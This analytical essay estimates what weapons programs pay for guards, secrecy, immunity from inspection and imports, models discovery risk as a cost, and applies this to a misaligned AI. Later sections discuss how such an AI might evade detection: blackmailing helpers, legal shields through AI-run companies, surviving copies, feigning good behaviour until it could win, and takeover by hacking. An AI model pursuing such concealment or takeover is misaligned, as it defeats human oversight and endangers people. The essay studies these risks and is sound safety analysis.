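| Program | Protections it had | How it got them | Recorded price | How long they lasted | How they ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
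| Manhattan Project | All four, though courts and Congress examined its land purchases | Wartime law, allied governments | $7.7 million for land; about $114 million in all missing from its budget | 1942–1945 | They held until the government announced the bomb |
| Soviet biological program | Guarded sites, secrecy laws, immunity from inspection | State power | Unknown; the records are still classified | 1928–1992 | The Soviet Union collapsed |
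| Iraq | All four, with inspectors visiting only declared sites | State power, oil money, Western export licences | About $10 billion for the program; almost $100 billion in lost oil sales afterwards | About ten years | Defeat in war, then compulsory inspection |
| Iran | Guarded sites, secrecy laws, partial immunity, restricted imports | State power, treaty rights | About $300 million a year for its nuclear agency; roughly $100 billion lost to sanctions by 2012 | Almost 23 years after exposure | Bombing in 2025, though Iran still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites |
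| Aum Shinrikyo | Private land, cautious police, purchases at home | Money, religious registration | $30 million for its main plant; nothing for the police's caution | About five years | Police raids |
| Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan | Territory closed to foreign police, easy imports | Cash and fighters for the Taliban | $10–20 million a year | Five years | Invasion |
| Islamic State | Territory, laboratories, free movement inside its borders | Conquest | Up to $580 million for its army in 2016 | Three years in Mosul | Military defeat |

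The prices can't be ranked because they cover different things, but the durations are easier to compare. The three groups without a state kept their protections for about 13 years in total, an average of a little over four years each. The Soviet program ran for 64 years. The four-year average is probably too low, because the table would omit any private program that finished or gave up unnoticed.

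### Guards

Armed guards have the clearest price. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that builds and maintains American warheads, employs more than 2,200 of them. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, Congress gave the agency $1,245 million for site security in fiscal year 2026, including $666 million for the guard force. That is about $300,000 per guard, including training, weapons and vehicles.

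The agency requested slightly more for 2027, $1,306 million. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that House appropriators proposed a total NNSA budget 17 percent below the request, so the 2026 figure is firmer.

Fifty guards, roughly enough to keep ten on duty around the clock, would cost $15 million a year at $300,000 each. That is a little less than the low estimate of al-Qaeda's payments to the Taliban, about $18 million in 2026 dollars. A private group would probably pay its guards less than the NNSA does, because federal guards train to protect nuclear weapons against a determined attack.

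The NNSA spends 6 percent of its own weapons budget on this security, or about 10 percent including secure transport and cybersecurity. An estimate that uses today's American budget as a benchmark therefore already includes the cost of guards.

The department also charges outside customers part of the cost of security when they commission work at its sites, and it expected to collect about $51 million this way in 2026. These charges are the closest thing to a rental price for a guarded site, but the government provides the site and knows what work the customers are having done there.

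American law also lets private companies hold weapons-usable nuclear material under licence. *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires each company to protect its site against theft or sabotage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear work, approves the security plans. For the most sensitive quantities, the regulation sets an objective of "high assurance" (FindLaw), and the Commission has published guidance on writing the plan (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1994). The company must have written procedures for its guards and armed response team, and someone with authority to direct them must always be on site (eCFR).

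These rules impose duties that the company must pay for itself. A licensed company can lawfully hire armed guards because it has told the regulator what it holds and lets inspectors in. A private owner who wants lawful guards around such material must therefore give up immunity from inspection.

### Secrecy

The American government spent $18.39 billion to protect classified information in the 2017 fiscal year, and its contractors spent another $1.49 billion, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. The government's spending included $6.59 billion on computer systems, $5.45 billion on management and planning, and between $2 billion and $3 billion each on physical security and staff vetting. The office warned that nobody could audit the agencies' figures. It stopped giving a total in the following year's report, as Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018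 Classification Report to the President* (2019) pointed out.

That total covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the diplomats, so it is a poor guide to what one weapons program would spend. An early stage of the Brookings study that Schwartz directed produced a more relevant figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Arms Buildup Cost U.S. $4 Trillion, Study Says* reported in 1995 that the United States had spent $25 billion on secrecy, security and arms control together, out of nearly $4 trillion for the arsenal. This is about 0.6 percent, or $500 million a year over half a century, and secrecy alone must have cost less.

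Arjun Makhijani, who worked on the study, told the newspaper that official counts had caught only 10 percent of the real cost. Most of the missing 90 percent was for bombers, missiles, command systems and air defence. Other agencies appear to contribute much less to protection. In *Nuclear Security Spending*, Schwartz and Choubey found at least $52.4 billion of nuclear weapons spending in the 2008 budget and attributed only $612 million of it to the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI. They had to leave out classified programs and most of the related intelligence work, so the true contribution was larger by an unknown amount.

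Secrecy accounts for a small share of what a state spends on nuclear weapons. That share pays for locks, computers and background checks, but not for the threat of prison for revealing secrets.

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure how long groups keep secrets in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance each year of exposing it, and estimated that chance from three American cases:

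- the National Security Agency's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013;
- the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated;
- the FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence.

The lowest rate of exposure was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a group of a hundred would expose its secret about once in 2,500 years.

That result is not credible for a private weapons program, mainly because all three cases involved government agencies. Snowden's colleagues risked prison if they talked, and anyone who complained inside the government was complaining to the organisation responsible. Grimes's rate therefore already includes the effect of state protection, which a private group lacks. The Tuskegee doctors also published papers about their study, so it was hardly a well-kept secret.

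The rate depends heavily on what counts as a leak. Grimes counted only exposures that made a secret public, and at his rate of four in a million, the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers would have exposed it once or twice in three years. The project's security officers, who also counted careless talk, investigated more than 1,500 disclosures.

A hundred people who talked as often as the Manhattan Project's workers would produce about 0.4 disclosures a year. If one in ten disclosures reached the police and led to a search, the discovery rate from leaks alone would be about 4 percent a year, a hundred times higher than Grimes's figure implies. The one-in-ten share is a guess, but any estimate has to assume some such share.

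### Immunity from inspection

No one sells immunity from inspection. In most countries with independent courts, private owners get a little of it free, because the police usually need a warrant and a judge needs grounds to issue one. Aum benefited from this for about five years. But the protection ends once there is good evidence against the owner, which is when a weapons program needs it most.

Stronger protection has to come from a government or an army. The closest guide to the price is what al-Qaeda paid the Taliban, $18 million to $36 million a year in 2026 dollars. But the Taliban already sympathised with al-Qaeda, and a host that knows they were overthrown after sheltering it might ask for more or refuse. An army like the Islamic State's costs far more.

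An actor that cannot find a willing host cannot buy immunity at any price. In the sum set out at the beginning, R for immunity is then infinite, and the actor bears L, the expected loss from going without it.

### Imports since 1995

Iran's importers paid a surcharge to get around sanctions. Private buyers face a different obstacle, because since Aum's attack governments have made it much harder for anyone without state backing to own, buy or ship what a weapons program needs.

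The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to criminalize work on chemical weapons by anyone under their jurisdiction, and the United States did so in 1998. In 2001 Congress made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. That same year, Britain made it an offence to help develop a nuclear weapon without authority. Such laws close the legal gap that hampered the Japanese police in the Aum case.

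The broadest change came in April 2004, when the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. The exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold enrichment equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea, had alarmed its members a few months earlier. The resolution binds every UN member and contains three main obligations:

1. Governments must not support non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
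2. They must pass and enforce laws forbidding non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use such weapons.
3. They must account for and guard sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports.

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", the same words that OPCW investigators later used for the Islamic State. The resolution does not forbid a government's own weapons, though other treaties may. The Security Council thus wrote the difference between states and everyone else into binding law. Enforcement is weaker than the text, because each government drafts its own laws and the committee that monitors their progress can advise but not punish.

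Export rules have also tightened. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's purchases, the main nuclear exporters agreed in 1992 to control dual-use equipment as well as nuclear equipment. Many countries now have "catch-all" rules that require a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are meant for a weapons program. Governments publish lists of barred buyers and expect companies to check who their customers are and what the goods are for.

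A group with no lawful use for sensitive equipment can't answer those questions truthfully. The new rules may slightly raise the prices it pays, but their larger effect is to make discovery more likely, because each purchase puts the group in contact with someone who has a duty to ask questions and a reason to call the authorities. Nobody has measured how much more likely, and too few private programs are known since 1995 to find out.

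### Turning risk into cost

A discovery rate can be converted into money. Suppose a program spends c dollars a year, needs T years of work, and faces a constant discovery rate h. The technical work then costs c × T. The calculation has three steps.

1. The chance of finishing before discovery is e^(−hT), so an actor that keeps trying needs e^(hT) attempts on average for each success.
2. An attempt costs c for each year it survives. Because some attempts end early, the average spending per attempt is c(1 − e^(−hT))/h.
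3. Multiplying the two gives the expected spending per success:

c(e^(hT) − 1)/h

Dividing this by cT, the cost of one undisturbed program, gives the factor by which the risk multiplies the cost. The table applies it to a program that needs five years and $10 million a year. The three discovery rates are illustrative, not estimates for any real program.

| Discovery rate h | Chance of discovery within one year | Chance of finishing in five years | Multiplier on cT | Expected spending per success |
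|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 61% | 1.3 | $65 million |
| 0.3 | 26% | 22% | 2.3 | $116 million |
| 0.7 | 50% | 3% | 9.2 | $459 million |

As the risk increases, the cost rises slowly at first and then very fast. A risk of 0.1 adds less than a third to the cost, which is smaller than the uncertainty in most weapons budgets. A risk of 0.7 makes the program nine times as expensive.

The cases give some idea of the real rates. The Soviet record of fatal accidents suggested a discovery rate of about 6 percent a year from one cause. Over five years, that gives a multiplier of 1.2 and a 74 percent chance of finishing. The three groups without a state each lost their protection once in a combined 13 years, or about 0.23 losses a year. Over the same five years, that rate would give a multiplier of 1.9 and a 32 percent chance of finishing. It is not strictly a discovery rate, because al-Qaeda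 and the Islamic State lost their territory for reasons unrelated to their weapons work. It would also be lower if the cases included successful or abandoned programs.

The product hT matters more than either number alone. Hiding more carefully can lower the discovery rate, but it usually slows the work. Aum, for example, stopped its biological work for more than a year because it feared a police raid. If a group halves h from 0.3 to 0.15 but takes ten years instead of five, its chance of finishing stays at 22 percent and its expected spending doubles.

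The formula also leaves out what the actor loses when the authorities catch it. If each discovery costs K in seized property and imprisoned members, the expected spending per success rises by K(e^(hT) − 1), where e^(hT) − 1 is the average number of failures before a success. At a rate of 0.3 there are about three and a half failures per success, so losing $20 million each time would add about $70 million to the program's $116 million.

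#### If there is only one attempt

The multiplier makes sense only for an actor that can start again after each discovery. Most groups can't, and Aum could not after the raids of 1995. The multiplier also assumes that attempts are independent, but prisoners can reveal the rest of a program, as Suleiman al-Afari did with the Islamic State's.

If the actor has only one attempt, extra money held in reserve is useless, and the chance of success is e^(−hT). At a rate of 0.7, the actor in the table would have a 3 percent chance of success and would expect to spend only about $14 million, because the authorities would usually stop it early. The low expected cost would then be a sign of failure, and no budget figure could express the difference between this actor and a state with the same plan.

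### What drug prices show about risk

Economists of crime have treated risk as a cost for decades. "Risks and Prices" (Reuter and Kleiman, 1986) argues that drug dealers demand payment for risking prison or violence, as miners and deep-sea divers are paid for dangerous work, and that they pass this cost on to their customers. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) restates the theory and tests it against later evidence.

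In their simplest example, the police seize a third of all drugs, so dealers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that customers use. By the formula above, a program with a two-thirds chance of finishing likewise needs an average of 1.5 attempts per success.

Caulkins and Reuter also break down the retail price of cocaine in 1990. The wholesale price in Colombia accounted for 1 percent. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent and compensation for physical risk 33 percent, though the physical risk figure comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the drug market there was unusually violent. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smuggling a kilogram of cocaine over the same route added about $13,500 to its price.

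In that breakdown, payment for risk was about three and a half times payment for labour. A weapons program that hired strangers might have to raise wages by a similar factor. Believers like Aum's monks and nuns can work for far less than market wages, though fewer of them are experts.

Illegality also makes the work less efficient. Drug dealers package their product by hand because owning machinery is risky, although machines could do the job for a small fraction of the cost. Aum and the Islamic State also lost efficiency when they moved or divided their work to hide it. These losses lengthen T, and they don't appear in any state's budget.

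Later evidence suggests that we should not expect much precision. Between 1985 and 2005 a cocaine seller's risk of prison in the United States probably rose more than fivefold, yet the price of cocaine fell by three quarters. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that banning a drug, even with modest enforcement, raises its price a great deal, while tougher enforcement afterwards adds little. If weapons programs behave in the same way, losing a licence adds much more to their costs than any later increase in policing. The comparison is limited because the drug trade has thousands of sellers and successful shipments pay for lost ones, whereas a weapons program sells nothing and may get only one chance.

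### When state budgets overstate the cost

There is strong evidence for the opposite claim, that a small actor would skip most of what states paid for: large-scale production, several technical routes at once, and stockpiles. The United States made roughly 70,000 nuclear weapons, at a peak rate of 25 a day in the 1960s. The Brookings figures put secrecy and related work at $25 billion, the bombs themselves at $375 billion, and abandoned programs at $75 billion, including $6 billion for a nuclear-powered aircraft engine. Dividing $375 billion by 70,000 gives about $5 million per weapon, but this average is a poor guide to the cost of a first weapon, which has to include the plants.

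The Manhattan Project cost more because it followed two routes at once, making uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford, since nobody knew in 1942 which would be ready first. Without Oak Ridge, the project would have cost about 37 percent as much, ignoring the work done at each site to support the other. A state still pays for things an outsider would not want. The National Nuclear Security Administration is running seven warhead programs at once, and its new uranium building at Oak Ridge will cost $10.35 billion, which the Department of Energy attributes partly to its own overly optimistic estimates.

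Some of this excess was insurance. An actor that chooses only one route can lose everything if it fails, and one that ignores safety rules is more likely to have an accident that attracts the police. Published benchmarks also tend to come from successful programs. If half of all projects fail, as Hymans's count suggests, and failures cost as much as successes, a state with all four protections would still spend about twice a successful program's budget for each success.

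We can use the risk multiplier to calculate when the missing protections outweigh the excess. If an actor could do the technical work for some share of the state's budget, that budget understates the actor's expected spending only if the multiplier is larger than one divided by that share. The next table gives the discovery rate at which the two effects cancel for a five-year program, with no penalty K and no payments for guards or a haven.

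| Share of the state's budget the actor needs | Multiplier at which the effects cancel | Discovery rate | Chance of finishing at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.04 | 81% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.25 | 28% |
| 37% (Manhattan Project without Oak Ridge) | 2.7 | 0.35 | 18% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.72 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.3 | 0.2% |

If an actor needs most of what the state spent, even a small risk of discovery makes the state's budget too low an estimate of the actor's costs. Anyone trying to enrich uranium on an industrial scale is probably in this position, since enrichment plants accounted for most of the Manhattan Project's spending and are hard to hide. If an actor needs only 1 percent of the budget, the estimate is too low only when discovery is almost certain. Aum's small laboratories were probably closer to this second case.

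Whether protection is worth buying also depends on the size of the program. At a discovery rate of 0.3, a program that spends $1 million a year and has no haven expects to spend about $12 million per success. A haven at $18 million to $36 million a year, or $90 million to $180 million over five years, would cost it many times more than the expected loss from discovery. A program that spends $1 billion a year expects to lose an extra $6.6 billion to discovery, so the same haven would be a bargain if it worked. But programs of that size are also the kind that foreign governments bomb, and a haven gives little protection against air strikes.

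## An AI without a state

An AI that tried to build weapons against its developer's wishes would start with less protection than Aum Shinrikyo had. Aum owned land, and its members had the ordinary rights of Japanese citizens. An AI system owns nothing, and the company that runs it can read its records, copy it or delete it without a court order.

### Other people's buildings

AI systems run on chips in data centres. The owner of the building pays for the electricity and can turn the machines off. Some data centres have guards and fences like those of a weapons laboratory, but the guards work for the owner, who would want to stop a system that was misusing the machines.

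In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs trying to overpower humanity would need an "AI headquarters", which he defines as "property they control where they can safely operate servers and factories". Human allies might buy or rent it, so that on paper it belonged to people, or a government might agree to shelter it. The AIs might also work from a company's servers while appearing to do the company's business.

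Karnofsky thinks a fairly small property could house a huge population of AIs, but his own figures make this doubtful with present chips. He assumes that training the first AI with roughly human abilities takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. A leading AI chip does around 10^15 calculations a second, enough for about ten copies, so running 300 million at once would take some 30 million chips, which nobody could hide. A warehouse with a thousand chips could run about 10,000 copies, still far more than the dozen or so insiders who did most of Aum's weapons work.

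A weapons program needs territory for more than its computers. It also needs rooms and equipment, and it needs people to do the skilled laboratory and construction work until robots can.

An AI that made a deal with a government would be in a position like al-Qaeda's under the Taliban. The AI could offer research as well as cash, and a government might value that research far above the $18 million to $36 million a year, in 2026 dollars, that al-Qaeda paid the Taliban. But the host government would control the power supply and could seize the computers with the AI still on them, and no court would enforce the deal.

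### Helpers who can talk

A state can imprison people who reveal its secrets, but no law punishes anyone for reporting a misbehaving AI, and some laws require such reports. According to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*, from January 2027 New York will require AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to report incidents promptly and to annually audit their protections against biological weapons and hacking.

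An AI that did most of the thinking itself would need fewer people than a human group, so it should have fewer leaks. At the Manhattan Project's rate, ten helpers would produce about 0.04 disclosures a year. If one in ten disclosures led to a search, as assumed earlier for a group of a hundred, leaks would lead to discovery at a rate of 0.4 percent a year.

That figure is probably too low, because the Manhattan Project's workers were patriotic and feared prison. An AI's helpers would have reasons to talk, especially if prosecutors offered them leniency. Recruiting them would also be risky. If the AI had to approach fifty people to find ten willing ones, and each had a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that none of them did would be about 8 percent. Karnofsky includes blackmail and threats among the ways an AI might win cooperation, but Aum's violence against defectors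 and their relatives was what finally led the police to the group.

### Personality is not immunity

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. People and corporations both have it, which is why a corporation can own property and sign contracts. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts twelve American states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI personhood, declare AI not conscious or take related steps. The post opposes rushing to decide. It notes that personhood might give AI systems an incentive to behave safely, but might also let them accumulate resources legally.

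| State | Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars personhood for AI, animals and natural features | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota, Utah | Bar personhood for AI | Laws since 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Signed in spring 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would bar personhood for AI | Passed the House 94 to 2; the session ended without a law |
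| Ohio | Would bar AI from being a spouse, officer, property holder, employee or employer | Unlikely to pass before a mid-December deadline |
| Kentucky | Would bar personhood and the use of AI as a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Delaware | Would allow companies run by an AI agent | Draft; legislature returns in January 2027 |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) gives the dates of the first three laws and the Oklahoma vote. It criticizes such laws for closing the question permanently, although a later legislature could repeal them. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) records votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2 for the Tennessee bill, and its *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. The bill tracker Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action on the Oklahoma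 bill after 21 April, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) says the sponsor hopes to revive some of his ideas.

WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026) lists the roles the Ohio bill would forbid. The bill's sponsor also chairs the committee that handles it, and he told reporters in November that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes the Kentucky plan.

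These bans may matter less than they appear to, because an AI might act through a company. Idaho's law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, does not change the legal status of existing corporations. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that software can already, in practice, own property and make contracts through ordinary business law. One critic replied that the survival of the human race might depend on rejecting his premises. Gervais and Nay (2023), in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, note that some states allow a limited liability company to exist with no human owner, for example after all the partners have died. They add that courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so one permissive state could be enough to let an AI-run company operate across the country.

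Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start such a company there because the rules require human involvement at several points, Government Technology reported. She and Bayern could both be right if a person has to set up the company but can then leave it to the software.

Delaware now proposes to make the arrangement explicit. In July 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) announced the plan for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" (draft bill in Delaware General Assembly, 2026). One member, a person or another company, would supply the capital, and an AI agent would manage the business. The member would not be liable for the company's debts unless the member failed to provide enough capital or used the company for fraud or lawbreaking (WHYY, *'Not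 putting brakes on'*).

The Delaware draft would give an AI-run company less privacy than an ordinary one, so a secret weapons program would gain nothing by applying to join its 30-month trial. The company's AI agent would have to log its activities. According to the law firm Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026), a committee of state officials would decide which companies could join the trial, and each company would have to tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity.

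Critics worry mainly about liability. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* quotes James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, warning that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". By contrast, National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI and is sued over harm it caused in California cannot plead that the AI acted autonomously. People who expect to pay for an AI's actions have a reason to watch it, so the California rule probably makes a hidden program more likely to be discovered, while a generous liability shield would make discovery less likely.

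In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) think almost any rights for AI would start a slippery slope towards disempowering humans. They want the law to require that AI systems be registered, stay under human control, and make decisions that people can read in court. They worry about AIs gradually gaining wealth and influence, which a right to own property could make easier.

Owning property would do much less for a weapons program than a state does. Aum Shinrikyo had land and legal status, but the police still entered its premises. If every state recognised AIs as legal persons, an AI could hold a laboratory in its own name, but a judge could issue a warrant to search it, as for any other owner's laboratory. An AI without legal personhood would have to put the laboratory in the name of a person or company, who could let the police in without a warrant.

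### Licences and customer checks

An AI's purchases would be subject to the same export licensing and customer checks as anyone else's. The people and companies buying for it count as non-state actors under UN Resolution 1540, so it hardly matters whether the software does too.

An AI could write convincing answers to a supplier's questions, but the answers would still have to match a real business at a real address. If the buyer were one of Delaware's proposed companies, it would also have to disclose that an AI was running it, which would probably prompt more questions.

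Rules have tightened since Aum's time, but these checks would still catch a large program more reliably than a small one, because a laboratory that orders little gives suppliers fewer chances to notice it.

### Copies, labour and patience

When the police close down a human group, they also lock up the people with the knowledge, and Aum never resumed its weapons work after 1995. The police can't arrest a copy of an AI, and if one survived on another computer, it would still have everything the lost copies knew. If discovered, the AI would lose equipment but not staff, so it would be more likely than a human group to get a second attempt. The risk formula therefore fits an AI better than it fitted Aum.

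After a failed attempt, a surviving copy of the AI would find it harder to try again. Prisoners such as Suleiman al-Afari revealed much of the Islamic State's chemical program. A seized copy could do an AI even more damage, because investigators can question it as often as they like, restarting it from the same point each time. The developer could also examine the other copies for the same behaviour and retrain them.

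Copies of an AI that work together also leave records. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an AI research institute, investigated about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, more than most human conspiracies put in writing.

AI labour might be much cheaper than human labour, but research was a small part of the cost of the first atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project spent about $144 million, or 8 percent of its budget, on Los Alamos and on research and development. If AI had done all of that work for free, the project would still have cost 92 percent as much. Even with that saving, the state's budget would underestimate the cost of a five-year program for an actor with about a 3 percent chance of being discovered each year. AI research might save more by showing early which route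 to abandon. Leaving out Oak Ridge, for example, would have saved over 60 percent of the budget.

Easily available expertise would matter more in a biological program. An AI might have told Aum's virologist what was going wrong with his bacteria. But an AI working through inexperienced people would find it hard to teach them skills that come from practice in the lab.

Patience is the advantage with the least precedent. Karnofsky imagines AIs that mostly behave well while people put more and more of them to work, and that act together only when they have a real chance of winning. He compares them to a population that avoids isolated, doomed attacks on its government until a revolution becomes possible. In the risk formula, the discovery rate applies only to the years when there is something to find, so an AI would not increase its risk of discovery by delaying its program. Asahara was in more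 of a hurry because he had a human lifespan and had prophesied an approaching catastrophe.

Waiting is also risky for an AI with hidden goals, because developers test their models and replace them with new ones. The longer it waited, the more likely the developer would be to discover its goals or replace it with a model that might not share them.

### Discovery in 2026

In July 2026, AI models from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability at the time, with some of their safeguards reduced, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). No human had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

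Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been affected too. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, when it asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials. That was eleven days after the attack began by Fortune's dates, or nine by accounts that put the start on 11 July.

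Other cases took longer to discover. OpenAI learned only in August that in June its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

If discovery took nine days on average, the discovery rate would be about 40 a year. An average of two months would make it about 6 a year, and a program lasting just one year would then have about one chance in 400 of finishing. Those rates are many times higher than the 0.23 losses a year among the groups without a state. They are a weak guide to a weapons program for several reasons:

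- Hugging Face was a victim with its own records and security staff, so it had a reason to look. A hidden laboratory may harm no outsider for years.
- The agents had no need to stay hidden for long. According to Washington Examiner, their purpose was to get past a common hacking evaluation. They took some 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and each failure could leave another trace.
- Nobody can count intrusions that remain undiscovered, so the known cases make discovery look faster than it is.
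- Once OpenAI knew, it could deal with the agents on its own computers. Police who suspected a physical program would still have to find the site.

A physical program could also be discovered in ways that an intrusion couldn't, such as through deliveries, neighbours, smells and accidents. Nobody has enough evidence to say whether discovery would be faster or slower than at Hugging Face, though the Aum and Iraq cases suggest it would be much slower.

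The July case is better evidence about how quickly a developer notices what its own systems are doing. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces related activity to May, when agents were already communicating with one another in unexpected ways. Early in July, agents caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems. OpenAI identified that attack on 19 July, about two weeks later, although it owned the computers and needed no permission to inspect them.

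### Working inside a state or company

An AI would not have to replace the four protections if it worked for an organisation that already had them. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes one way this could happen. In it, the United States and China create special economic zones where AI systems direct a rapid build-up of robots and factories with little of the usual regulation. In the darker of its two endings, the AIs only pretend to share human goals and kill almost everyone with biological weapons once robots can replace human workers.

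In such a zone the government would supply the guards, the secrecy, the exemption from inspection and the imported equipment. The budget argument's third premise, that an actor without a state must replace these protections or risk working without them, would not apply. The program budget would need no correction for missing protections, and the government would pay most of it.

Inherited protection keeps outsiders away from the site, but not the organisation's own staff. A weapons program hidden inside a drug factory is safe from journalists, but the factory's managers could still discover it unless they can't understand what the machines are doing or don't want to know.

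The Soviet biological program suggests that people in charge can miss a great deal, since neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin knew the full truth about it. Secrecy laws helped keep it from them, because subordinates who knew more risked prison if they talked. Such laws would also help conceal what an AI did at a secret government site, even from the government that wrote them. Unlike the Soviet officers, the AI would have no rank or trusted friends, so it would depend on staff continuing to believe what it told them.

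Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that an untrustworthy AI would get so far. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, or what people let it control, and argue that organisations will hand over power only after a system has proved reliable in less important work. A system that misread instructions or behaved dangerously would fail at that work.

That should stop a careless or clumsy AI. It would help much less against the patient AIs Karnofsky describes, which would behave well in minor jobs precisely because the jobs were minor. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem for developers to detect and fix. Whether they are right depends on how well tests can reveal a system's hidden goals. The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle this, because those agents were not behaving well while they waited.

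An AI could inherit weaker protection from a private company than from a state. A company has guards and confidentiality agreements, but its managers can't imprison a whistleblower or refuse a warrant. Governments therefore have some control over how much protection an AI could inherit. If they exempted AI-run factories from inspection to speed up construction, they would be giving those factories a kind of state protection that al-Qaeda paid at least $10 million a year for.

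### Takeover without a weapons program

The other reply is that a takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse, might not require a weapons program. Weapons budgets would then be the wrong benchmark, regardless of what they leave out.

A 2025 RAND Corporation report examined whether AI could achieve a more demanding outcome, human extinction, through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate warming of the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found this unlikely at present, though AI could cause great devastation if someone gave it the objective, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, says that to cause extinction an AI would have to aim for it, control the physical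 systems that create the threat, get people to help while hiding its actions long enough to succeed, and survive without humans to maintain it.

Two of those requirements, control of physical systems and concealment from the people who could stop the AI, resemble guarded sites and secrecy. RAND's analysis therefore supports the view that an AI would need more than money and technical skill, at least to cause extinction.

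Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that RAND put the steps in the wrong order. An AI would take control first, and could then kill people with simple technology, as governments have done in past genocides. It would not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years. If that is right, the AI would need no hidden weapons program before the takeover, and nobody could inspect one afterwards. But the reply says little about how the AI would gain control, which is the step RAND's requirements make difficult.

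Karnofsky suggests that AIs might build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, develop extremely powerful weapons, or infiltrate enough of the world's computers to disable or control everyone else's equipment. The first two are weapons programs, so AIs would face all the same problems with sites, helpers and purchases. The third needs computing power and time but no factory, so weapons budgets can't be used to estimate its cost.

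The 2026 intrusions are better evidence about takeover by hacking than about physical weapons, because they were themselves hacks. OpenAI's agents got into real companies' systems without human help, which makes such a takeover less far-fetched than it was in 2022. But the intrusions were discovered within days or weeks, and a takeover would have to go unnoticed across thousands of organisations or move too fast for any of them to respond. A system designed to hide might do better than these agents, which were trying to pass a test.

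Even if AIs gained control of computers, people could still cut the power or send soldiers to the data centres. The Islamic State's army cost nearly fifty times as much as its arms committee's basic budget, mostly because it had to hold territory against governments that wanted it back. If AIs also had to hold territory, even a corrected weapons budget would greatly underestimate the cost of a takeover. They might avoid that expense if people had already put them in charge of the army, but then we could learn almost nothing about the danger from the cost of a weapons program.
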